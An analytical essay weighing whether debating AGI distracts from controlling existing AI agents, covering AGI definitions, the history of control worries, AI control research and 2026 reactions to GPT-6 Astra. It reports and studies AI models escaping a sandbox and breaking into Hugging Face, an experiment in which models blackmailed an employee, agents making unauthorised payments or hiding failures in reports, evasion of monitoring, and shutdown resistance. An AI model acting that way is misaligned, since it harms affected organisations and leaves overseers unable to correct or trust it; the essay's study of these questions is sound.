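# Whether debating AGI distracts from controlling the AI systems we already have

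## The AGI question and the control question

In September 2026, two of the best-known executives in the AI industry suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI means an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do, though researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. Many people treat its arrival as the event to watch for. Others think the argument over whether it has arrived distracts from the more pressing question of whether people can oversee, correct and stop AI systems that act with growing independence.

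### The statements of September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a single point in time that everyone would recognise, but it had become "this blurry thing". He said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

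Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, was blunter. His company makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and on 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He had declared it twice before, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). In March his test for AGI was whether an AI could create a company worth $1 billion, but the September post did not mention that test. On Nvidia's most recent earnings call he had described the AGI milestone as senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived*. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026, as The Next Web noted in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), so Huang has a commercial reason to make the statement, though that does not make it false.

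The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, found in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man's statement gave a particular definition, test or threshold of evidence. OpenAI's official account did not use the term AGI when it announced the model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reported in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

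### Where the term came from and who took it up

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, on how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would affect the balance between armed states. He used the term for systems that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. He argued that fully automated arms production would pressure roughly equal rivals to start a build-up first, for fear of falling behind, and might also tempt them to strike first.

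The AI field got the phrase from a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002, not from Gubrud. The book was about powerful, broadly capable AI, and they thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term, and "general" troubled him because every real system is better at some problems than at others. But "strong AI", the phrase then in use, already had another meaning in philosophy, and it implied that existing programs were weak, which seemed insulting to people who had built a champion chess machine.

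Before business leaders adopted the term AGI, it belonged to a small, rather embattled group of researchers. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes how they kept working through the slump of the 1990s, when anyone who spoke of building thinking machines risked ridicule. They expected machines to reach the human level and then surpass it, because they saw no reason to think human intelligence was the peak. AI that greatly exceeds the best people at almost all cognitive tasks is usually called superintelligence. Musser finds that the two ideas have lately blurred, and that some people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

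For companies, the term AGI came to have legal and financial consequences. OpenAI's 2018 charter made beneficial AGI the company's mission. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI the following year, the two companies agreed that the arrival of AGI would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, so they needed a way to determine when it had arrived. Willison (2026) traces their attempts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. A 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026, new terms made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's "technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. If he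 is right, Brockman could speak of an AGI era in September without affecting either company's rights.

Investors picked up the term from the companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the promise of imminent AGI is central to the sales pitch of firms that need vast sums for computing power. The trading that followed Huang's post is only weak evidence that investors act on the word itself. Roytburg reports that on the first trading day, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 per cent, while Nvidia's fell 2 per cent. One analyst attributed the gains to OpenAI's return to the technical lead, which lifts the firms most exposed to OpenAI. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg to look at real interest rates instead. Each extra percentage point of expected growth should raise them by roughly one point, so if investors expected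 growth of 10 per cent a year, real rates would be near 10 per cent, and they are not.

Safety researchers cared for a different reason: they see a machine with human-level abilities across a broad range of tasks as a security matter, whoever profits from it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, argues in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that AI is likely to reach human level across a broad range of cognitive abilities if the trends of the past decade continue. He notes that the leading companies have said this is their goal. Such a system could also do AI research, and so help build its own successors.

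### What an agent is, and what it means to control one

A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one, while an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as code, a web browser, email or payments. Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange a birthday dinner for six. The agent reads the calendar to find a free evening, emails the guests, books a restaurant and pays the deposit. Reading the calendar changes nothing, but the emails reach other people and can't be recalled, and the deposit is real money. A chatbot would have drafted an invitation and left the rest to the user.

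Companies already use such errands to present their products. In OpenAI's video demonstration, Astra searched for food and booked a tennis court while it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game. Core Memory's *The Great Reset at OpenAI*, an interview with Altman and Brockman, mentions a "personal AGI" that knows its owner's calendar and taste and books a concert ticket without asking.

"Without asking" describes autonomy, which is how much a system does without a person choosing or approving each step. The dinner assistant might ask before every email, only before it spends money, or not at all. Oversight means that people, or tools working for them, watch what the system does and can step in. For example, the user might read the emails before they go out, or the bank might send an alert when a payment exceeds a limit. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," Bengio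 said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, where he contrasted chatbots, which keep a person in the loop, with agents that may work on a problem for hours or days.

Controllability is how reliably people can direct, correct, limit and stop a system, and oversight alone does not secure it. A user may see every step in a log, but their instruction to stop may reach the assistant after it has paid the deposit, or the assistant may work around a new instruction so that it can still book the dinner.

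Loss of control, at the far end, covers situations in which people can no longer correct or stop one or more AI systems, or can do so only with great effort or loss. An unwanted restaurant booking does not qualify, because the user can ring the restaurant and withdraw the assistant's access to the bank account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, describes much graver cases of systems operating outside anyone's control, which might happen if they learned to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, compared existing definitions and found that some require only a loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others apply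 only to cases with no clear way to regain control. Its own scheme has three grades, called deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

Alignment concerns what a system aims at, whereas control concerns whether people can correct the system, whatever its aims. If the dinner assistant chooses a restaurant because the restaurant pays it a commission, its aims are wrong, but a user who notices can cancel. An assistant whose aims exactly match its user's may still be hard to control if it acts too quickly for the user to take back a mistaken instruction. OpenAI's Brockman called Astra "our most aligned model yet", but the company also acknowledged, as Axios reported, that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations that test whether a model can evade oversight. Both statements can be true, but together they mean that anyone who relies on the model's good aims is less able to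 check whether it has them.

### An older worry

People worried about controlling machines long before anyone spoke of AGI. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published an article in *Science* on the moral consequences of automation. He argued mainly that a machine may finish acting before its operators have understood what it is doing, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop the car. If people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, Wiener wrote, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they have put into it is the one they really desire. His argument links control to alignment, because the less people can interfere with a machine, the more important it is to give it the right aim. This applies even to machines less clever than a person, and one of Wiener's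 examples was a program that played draughts.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written that program, replied in the same journal later that year. He objected that a machine has no will of its own and does only what its programmers have told it to do. Wiener's worry largely stands despite this objection, because he had in mind a machine that faithfully carries out a badly chosen instruction.

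In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Today's question about AGI descends partly from his essay, which has the danger begin at a certain level of ability, whereas Wiener saw danger wherever a machine outruns the people in charge of it.

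Later writers turned these worries into research problems. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable enough system a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the phrase "control problem" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described corrigibility, the property of a system that cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down, and found it hard to specify mathematically. Before OpenAI existed, Brockman ran a weekly reading group on such thought experiments at the payments company Stripe. He told Stratechery that the subject was "more philosophy at the time".

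The control question has since become an engineering problem. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, began to study how to get useful work from a model while assuming that it may be trying to deceive its operators. They called this AI control. In their experiments a weaker but trusted model, with a little human help, checked code that a stronger model had written. The method deliberately leaves open whether the stronger model is aligned. The need for such work was no longer hypothetical by July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

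### The two questions

Near the end of the Stratechery interview, the interviewer asked Brockman whether AI systems that need fewer and fewer rules and work things out for themselves would inevitably become uncontrollable. Brockman called this central to the current moment and said "we're into the AGI era now". He then discussed pacing, safety standards and monitoring, and said OpenAI was building its systems in a way that keeps them controllable.

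Whether a system is AGI depends on which cognitive tasks it can do, and how well, compared with people. Answering that requires a definition of AGI and a way to test against it. Whether people can control the system depends on which tools and accounts it can reach, how fast it acts, and whether anyone watching has the means to stop it.

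## The distraction argument, premise by premise

Some writers who worry about control want more than to keep the two questions apart. They think the argument over AGI gets in the way, and that anyone who cares about control should drop it. Huxiu's *AI突破“控制门槛”比AGI何时到来更关键* (2026) comes closest to making the whole case in one place. It is a Chinese commentary that appeared seventeen days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and its title means roughly that AI crossing a "control threshold" matters more than when AGI arrives. The full argument has five premises:

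1. No agreed, observable point marks the arrival of AGI, so the question of whether it has arrived cannot guide action.
2. Controllability depends on a system's autonomy and access and on the oversight around it, not on whether the system counts as AGI.
3. Systems in use now already raise control problems.
4. The AGI debate takes attention, money or lawmaking away from those problems.
5. No later threshold changes the control problem so much that it needs separate preparation.

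The conclusion is that people who care about control should set the AGI question aside.

### What the premises claim

Premise 1 is about whether the concept of AGI is useful. The Huxiu commentary recounts how people took chess as the mark of high intelligence, then Go, then professional exams, and moved the line each time a program succeeded. It adds that the Industrial Revolution has no exact start date either. Brockman himself finds AGI blurry, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that it is a milestone at all. If they are right, nobody could hold a company to a promise of extra safeguards "once AGI arrives." Still, a blurred boundary can sometimes guide action, as when drivers slow down in fog without agreeing on where mist ends and fog begins.

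Premise 2 concerns what makes a system hard to control. An agent that performs a million operations a day with 99.9 per cent accuracy makes a thousand mistakes a day, according to a Huxiu article, and some of those may be payments or deleted databases. The same accuracy sounds reliable in a program that only answers questions. Tondapu, in *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*, gives an example from banking: a system that flags a suspicious transaction provides information, while one that can freeze the account exercises authority, even though both could run on the same model.

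Premise 3 is a factual claim about the present. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), agents may silently delete files, make unauthorised payments or write reports that conceal their failures. The best-known incidents are weaker evidence for the premise than they look, because they happened in tests rather than in set-ups customers were using. Tondapu points out that when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems, the companies were running evaluations with reduced safeguards, weak boundaries or misconfigured environments.

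Premise 4 is that AGI and the control of existing AI systems compete for time, money or political will. This is true only if what people devote to AGI would otherwise have gone to control. A debate about AGI can be empty without taking anything away from control, and it might even interest people in control who would otherwise never have thought about it.

Premise 5 requires the largest assumption of any premise. It holds only if the methods people use to control today's agents will, with ordinary improvement, keep working on whatever systems come next. This is consistent with Wiener's view but not with Good's, because Good tied the danger to a level of ability.

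### An older complaint about distraction

Critics have long complained that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI already does through bias, loss of privacy and loss of jobs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs this complaint as the "Distraction Argument", one of three popular objections to discussing existential risk. The two sides fear different things. A hiring program that marks down women's applications, for example, does harm even though its owner can switch it off at any moment.

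Both sides of the argument about AGI and control may fear a system that nobody can stop, but they disagree about when to raise the alarm. One side would raise it when a machine reaches human-level ability in all areas, and the other when someone gives an ordinary agent a bank login.

Writers often mix the two complaints. An opinion piece in ITWeb, a South African technology publication, makes the control argument when it warns that an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can cause major harm without being superintelligent. It also objects that talk of superintelligence diverts attention from surveillance, insecure products and data centres' water use, which is mostly the older complaint. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) makes almost only the older complaint. It calls AGI a vague term that helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect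 billions in investment and public money.

In an opinion article some years ago, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu listed harms from existing AI and concluded that people should "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* compared this to saying that, since climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. The comparison is fair, because present harm is a reason to act now but isn't evidence about what comes later. Premise 5 therefore needs support other than premise 3.

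### AGI as a myth

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects the idea of AGI outright. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, is subtitled "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". The Internet Governance Project (2024) lists three fallacies that he found behind stories of AGI catastrophe when he first set out the case. They are believing that a machine could have a general intelligence like a person's, attributing human goals, desires and self-preservation to machines, and assuming that superior calculating ability brings power. He therefore argues that lawmakers who prepare for an imaginary machine neglect what people actually do with AI.

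His point about power helps the distraction argument most. If calculating ability does not by itself give a machine control of money, factories or weapons, then anyone estimating how much damage a system could do should look at its access, which is the approach in premise 2. His point also makes the present look less safe, because people are now giving AI systems that access.

His point about human motives is weaker. It works against the idea that a machine will be afraid to die, but not against Omohundro's argument about shutdown, which assumes that the machine has a goal and doesn't depend on anything like fear. Mueller regards a misaligned system as an error that people can correct, but we need evidence about actual agents to know whether they can.

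Premise 5 does not follow even if AGI is a myth. Nobody needs to prepare for something that will never exist, but a system can cross an important line without being generally intelligent. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, which according to Mondaq's *The Hornet Guide To AGI And AI Risk* means it can find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit well-protected systems unaided. A hospital whose network Astra could enter is at risk whether or not Astra is AGI. Even if Mueller is entirely right about general intelligence, there might still be thresholds that call for preparation.

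### AGI as a goal for research

Sixteen researchers at universities, companies and non-profit groups make a narrower version of the complaint in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). They describe six traps that make it harder for a field to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

The most familiar trap is called the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and wrongly suppose they want the same thing. In "supercharging bad science", vague concepts lead to experiments that can't prove a claim wrong. For example, a researcher may say that a model has "imagination" because it links objects to a wider visual context, without asking whether this resembles what people do when they imagine. Researchers presume value-neutrality when they present a choice about what society should want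 as a purely technical one. In a goal lottery, money, fashion or luck decides which goal wins. The paper's example is the chase for top benchmark scores, which brings reputation and funding although the scores poorly predict how a model performs in real use.

Generality debt builds up when people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions, much like the shortcuts that programmers must later fix. The paper counts eight different meanings of "generality" in machine learning and complains that most papers don't specify which one they are using. The last trap, normalised exclusion, leaves affected communities and other disciplines out of the choice of goals. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025), by one of the paper's sixteen authors, observes that labour unions have had little say in AGI even though its makers mostly agree that it is meant to transform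 labour.

The paper recommends varied, specific goals and wider participation in choosing them. An obvious reply is that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. The paper concedes that it cannot rule this out, but argues that people usually want AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. It also argues that the word now carries so much hype that careful definitions will not help.

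None of the six traps is about stopping a machine, and a field could fall into all of them while its systems remained easy to switch off. Generality debt comes closest to the control question. The paper cites an argument that engineers struggle to test a system under "standard operating conditions" when its makers advertise it for every environment. An overseer has the same difficulty, because abnormal behaviour is hard to spot in a system with no normal use. Otherwise the paper supports premise 1 and a version of premise 4 in which AGI crowds out other research.

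Salvaggio says that AGI also distracts lawmakers from better-defined goals within reach. He cites a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 77 per cent preferred prioritising systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The survey is good evidence of what researchers think should come first, but it does not show whether AGI has displaced other goals.

### One year before AGI

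*The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong* (Acemoglu, 2024) makes the complaint differently and more carefully than his earlier article did. Acemoglu uses "AGI" to mean a superintelligence that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, and he thinks it highly unlikely that AI is on the path to it. But his main argument assumes, for the sake of argument, that AGI will come.

Let T be the date AGI arrives, say 2040. Acemoglu assumes that AI systems will not act autonomously before T, and if they do, T is that earlier date. One year before T, AI is already extremely capable and is controlled by some group of people, which he calls Corporation X. If Corporation X wanted to destroy democracy, it could use its AI to do so, and the safeguards built into its models would not stop it because it controls the models. It might also undermine democracy unintentionally, for instance by enriching its shareholders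 until inequality became too great for democratic government to function. A rival, Corporation Y, would be no protection, since competition could make both more ruthless. So the threat that people expect from AGI arrives before AGI does, and even perfectly aligned AI would not remove it. Acemoglu's remedy is stronger institutions to restrain technology companies and hold governments to account.

The argument works well against anyone who thinks the danger begins when a machine becomes superintelligent. Its weak point is the assumption about autonomy. Agents already work for long stretches without approval, and some of OpenAI's have escaped their sandbox. If that counts as self-acting, T has passed under Acemoglu's own rule, and he can no longer assume that people are in charge.

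If it does not count, the argument stands, but the control it describes is some people's control over others. A dictatorship could have highly controllable AI systems that obey every instruction and stop at the press of a button, and its citizens would be no safer. Acemoglu recognizes the difference and says his problem is quite separate from alignment.

He also claims less than premise 5 requires. He replies to those who fear a superintelligence that misuse by people is the more immediate danger, but a later danger could still need its own preparation. By August 2026 he had a higher opinion of the technology. *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that only someone with their "head in the sand" could still regard AI as a stochastic parrot, a program that strings together plausible words without understanding.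 He praised AI's mathematical proofs and still wanted its development redirected, so his case for looking at who holds the power does not depend on a low estimate of what AI can do.

### Fear of losing control, without AGI as the alarm

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded DeepMind, fears that people will lose control of AI. On 7 January 2026 he wrote on X that "you can't steer something you can't control", as NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* reported. He wants containment to come before alignment. Containment, as he uses the word, is the ability to set boundaries on a system, restrict its agency and enforce the limits. He thinks alignment without enforceable limits amounts to "asking nicely".

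That post complained about too much talk of alignment. Two months earlier, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) rejected the idea of a race to AGI and proposed that people stop "endlessly debating capabilities or timing" and ask what the technology is for. This seems to support the distraction argument, but he also warns that a superintelligence able to keep improving itself would have to be contained again and again, forever, and says that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how this could be done. He prefers systems for particular fields such as medicine because he expects them to be easier to contain. Generality and self-improvement therefore matter a great deal to him, and he rejects premise 5.

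Suleyman has a commercial interest here too. Until October 2025, an agreement with OpenAI stopped Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. The essay appeared the following month and announced his new superintelligence team, which gave him a reason to present Microsoft's version as the controllable one. His concern about control has at least been consistent. After the break-in at Hugging Face, he called control "a really, really big challenge" and defended regulation, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*.

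Commentators in the autumn of 2026 took up the same fear with less interest in superintelligence. In The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, the corporate adviser Sridharan asks whether people can detect a failure before it spreads, withdraw a system's access and stop it. An inspector could ask a bank those questions now, without a theory of intelligence. Tondapu imagines a personal assistant that gains permissions one at a time, each of which makes it more useful and its mistakes more damaging. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* argues similarly that each decision a society makes to delegate a task may be sensible, yet together these decisions can leave people with formal authority but little control. If people lose control this way, a warning system that watches only for the arrival of AGI would miss it.

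The Social Europe commentary also describes a change that is more than gradual. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages before the Hugging Face break-in, and inspecting any single model would not have revealed their collective behaviour. This is a kind of threshold, but it concerns the number of agents and the communication between them, and no test of whether a model matches human ability would detect it.

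In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer (2026), writing with Nobel Suhendra, argues that a truly general intelligence would step back from an absurd instruction and question it, as a sensible employee would. On their view, the models that blackmailed an employee in an experiment or broke into Hugging Face did so because they were not general enough. This is reassuring about AGI, but it does not help the distraction argument. If general intelligence brings the ability to question a bad plan, then knowing how general a system is helps people judge how far to trust it, and they should not set the subject of AGI aside. It is doubtful that ability and judgement arrive together, though, since a person can understand why a plan is foolish and carry it out anyway.

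Others share the fear of losing control but draw the opposite conclusion. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, proposes ways to prevent AGI. His proposals conflict with premise 1 because they need a description of AGI clear enough for regulators to tell when a company is about to build it.

### What the conclusion needs

None of these writers relies on all five premises.

| Version | Relies on | Leaves open | Rejects |
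|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | – |
| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | 1, and 4 as applied to research | 2, 3, 5 | – |
| Acemoglu | 3 and 4, where control means who is in charge of AI | 1, 2, 5 | – |
| Suleyman | 2 in part, 3, 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Huxiu | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | – |

The Huxiu commentary is revealing because it comes so close to making the full argument. One of its section headings means "the greater the capability, the greater the risk", so it does not seem to deny that later systems could be harder to control. The site's summary describes public attention as moving from AGI to control, the opposite of what we would expect from premise 4.

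Critics of AGI repeat Premise 1 more than any other, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Suppose researchers agreed on an exact test for AGI. If the result didn't show whether people could stop the system, those who care about control could still ignore it. By itself, Premise 1 supports the narrower advice to keep the term "AGI" out of laws and safety policies that need a definite trigger.

The argument needs premise 2, but its wording matters. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* ("Could AI escape control and destroy humanity?"), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk as depending on a system's capabilities, its tendency to act against people's wishes and the environment in which it operates. Premise 2 is therefore wrong if it means that capability is irrelevant to control. A more defensible reading is that once people know what a system can do, what it can reach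 and who is watching it, they learn nothing more from calling it AGI. If that reading were also wrong, whether a system is AGI would itself be evidence about control.

Without premise 3, the debate has no present problem to distract from. AGI might still be the wrong thing to wait for, but the matter would no longer be urgent.

Without premise 4, the argument supports only the claim that the AGI question is idle, not that debating it is a distraction. Even if premise 4 is true, it takes a further judgement to get from "this debate has a downside" to "people should drop it". A question can get far too much public attention even though a few specialists are right to spend their careers on it. Dropping the debate might be good advice for a parliamentary committee with ten sitting days but bad advice for the field as a whole.

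The argument depends most on premise 5, which experts dispute. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a separate heading for the control of AGI and superintelligence, covering highly capable systems that may actively and strategically try to undermine the means of controlling them. It also warns that human operators' speed, expertise and attention limit which systems people could control even in principle. If a future system exceeds those limits, better versions of today's methods will not be enough, and preparation that begins only when the system appears will be late.

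In that case people could not set aside the question of what more capable systems will be able to do. They could still replace the question about AGI with several about particular abilities, such as whether a model can break into a defended network or hide its reasoning from a monitor. And if premises 2 and 3 hold, a bank deciding whether its agent may move customers' money has no reason to wait for the answers before limiting what the agent can do.

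## Whether AGI is a usable threshold

Premise 1 claims that no agreed, observable point marks the arrival of AGI, and that the question of whether it has arrived therefore cannot guide action. The first claim is fairly easy to check, because several groups have published definitions that anyone can apply to the same system. The second needs more care, because people often set workable thresholds for things that change gradually.

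### The main definitions

OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Willison, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system must do paid work better than people, but how it does so doesn't matter. It must also be autonomous, which the other definitions of AGI below don't require.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental skills and how good it is at each. Drawing on a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests, the paper divides cognition into ten abilities, each counting for 10 per cent of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system that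 scores 100 per cent is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, which the tests measure with tasks such as recalling a grocery list or the plot of a film from last weekend.

In February 2026 four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI was already here. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), informally defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). But they think people can recognise clear cases without one. A pocket calculator, for example, lacks the general intelligence a person has, even though it multiplies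 well.

Chen and his co-authors judge machines by what they do, as people judge each other. Johnson's account for the university describes three tiers of evidence: ordinary literacy and conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance at an olympiad, and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen's team found that leading models had reached the first two. The team doesn't require the third of a machine, because hardly any human reaches it. Nor does it require autonomy, and it compares language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked.

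Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, object that this redefines AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and they cite a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Legg and Hutter also gave a formula for the intelligence of an agent π:

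Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment μ, such as a maze or a game. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The formula ranks agents from less to more intelligent but doesn't set a score at which AGI begins, so somebody would still have to choose one.

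Quattrociocchi and his co-authors have two main objections to the evidence for AGI. One is that developers can game tests. They mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, by exploiting the judges' gullibility. The other is that a right answer may come from the wrong process. Pigeons have learned to pick out photographs that contain people, even ones they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they can reason flexibly about anything else. In one experiment, language models often matched people's ratings of news sources but stayed confident where people held back for lack of evidence. In another reply in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) similarly argues that because we know engineers built language models to predict text, their behaviour has an explanation that doesn't involve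 understanding.

The complaint about process fits badly with the appeal to Legg and Hutter, whose formula counts only the rewards an agent earns. The complaint about gaming is stronger. The claim that AI's successes in mathematics come from fast recombination of known techniques is harder to maintain now that GPT-6 Astra has improved a term that had stood for more than 80 years in a bound on large gaps between prime numbers. Marcus is also a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, so he evidently doesn't think AGI is impossible to define.

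### Four verdicts on one system

Applied to Astra, the model behind the statements of September 2026, these definitions give different answers.

| Definition | What it measures | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Paid work | Nobody has the evidence to say |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Probably not |
| Chen and colleagues | Broad competence, judged by behaviour | Yes, and so were earlier models |
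| Legg and Hutter | Goals achieved across environments | No answer, because the scale has no cut-off |

The charter's definition of AGI is hard to apply because relevant evidence is lacking. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports scores of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. Neither score shows whether Astra does most paid work better than the people who now do it. The charter also does not specify whether nursing and plumbing count as part of that work.

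Nobody seems to have published a Hendrycks score for Astra, but memory would be the main point of dispute. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes after it fills its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and search what came before. A generous examiner might count this as long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues probably wouldn't, since they warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area masks a weakness in another. Their examples include relying on a huge context window or an external search tool in place of real memory. If the notes don't count, Astra falls short of AGI even with full marks on everything else.

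On the view of Chen and his co-authors, by contrast, Brockman's announcement came at least seven months late.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly tested the claim that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess the claim under five families of definitions and one sceptical position. Only the definitions based on performance supported it. Three other families did not, the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the sceptical position gave no yes-or-no answer. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so others need to check the result, but the paper seems right that the definitions measure different quantities. More evidence about Astra will therefore not reconcile them.

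### How the test set-up changes the answer

People can disagree about Astra even when they use the same test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then reach the goal in as few actions as possible. About 500 members of the public played the games to provide a human baseline. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

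*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports two scores for the model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. For the higher score, ARC Prize used an adapter that switches on OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it grows too long.

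With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels. The memory features mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That was 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard harness. The best run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

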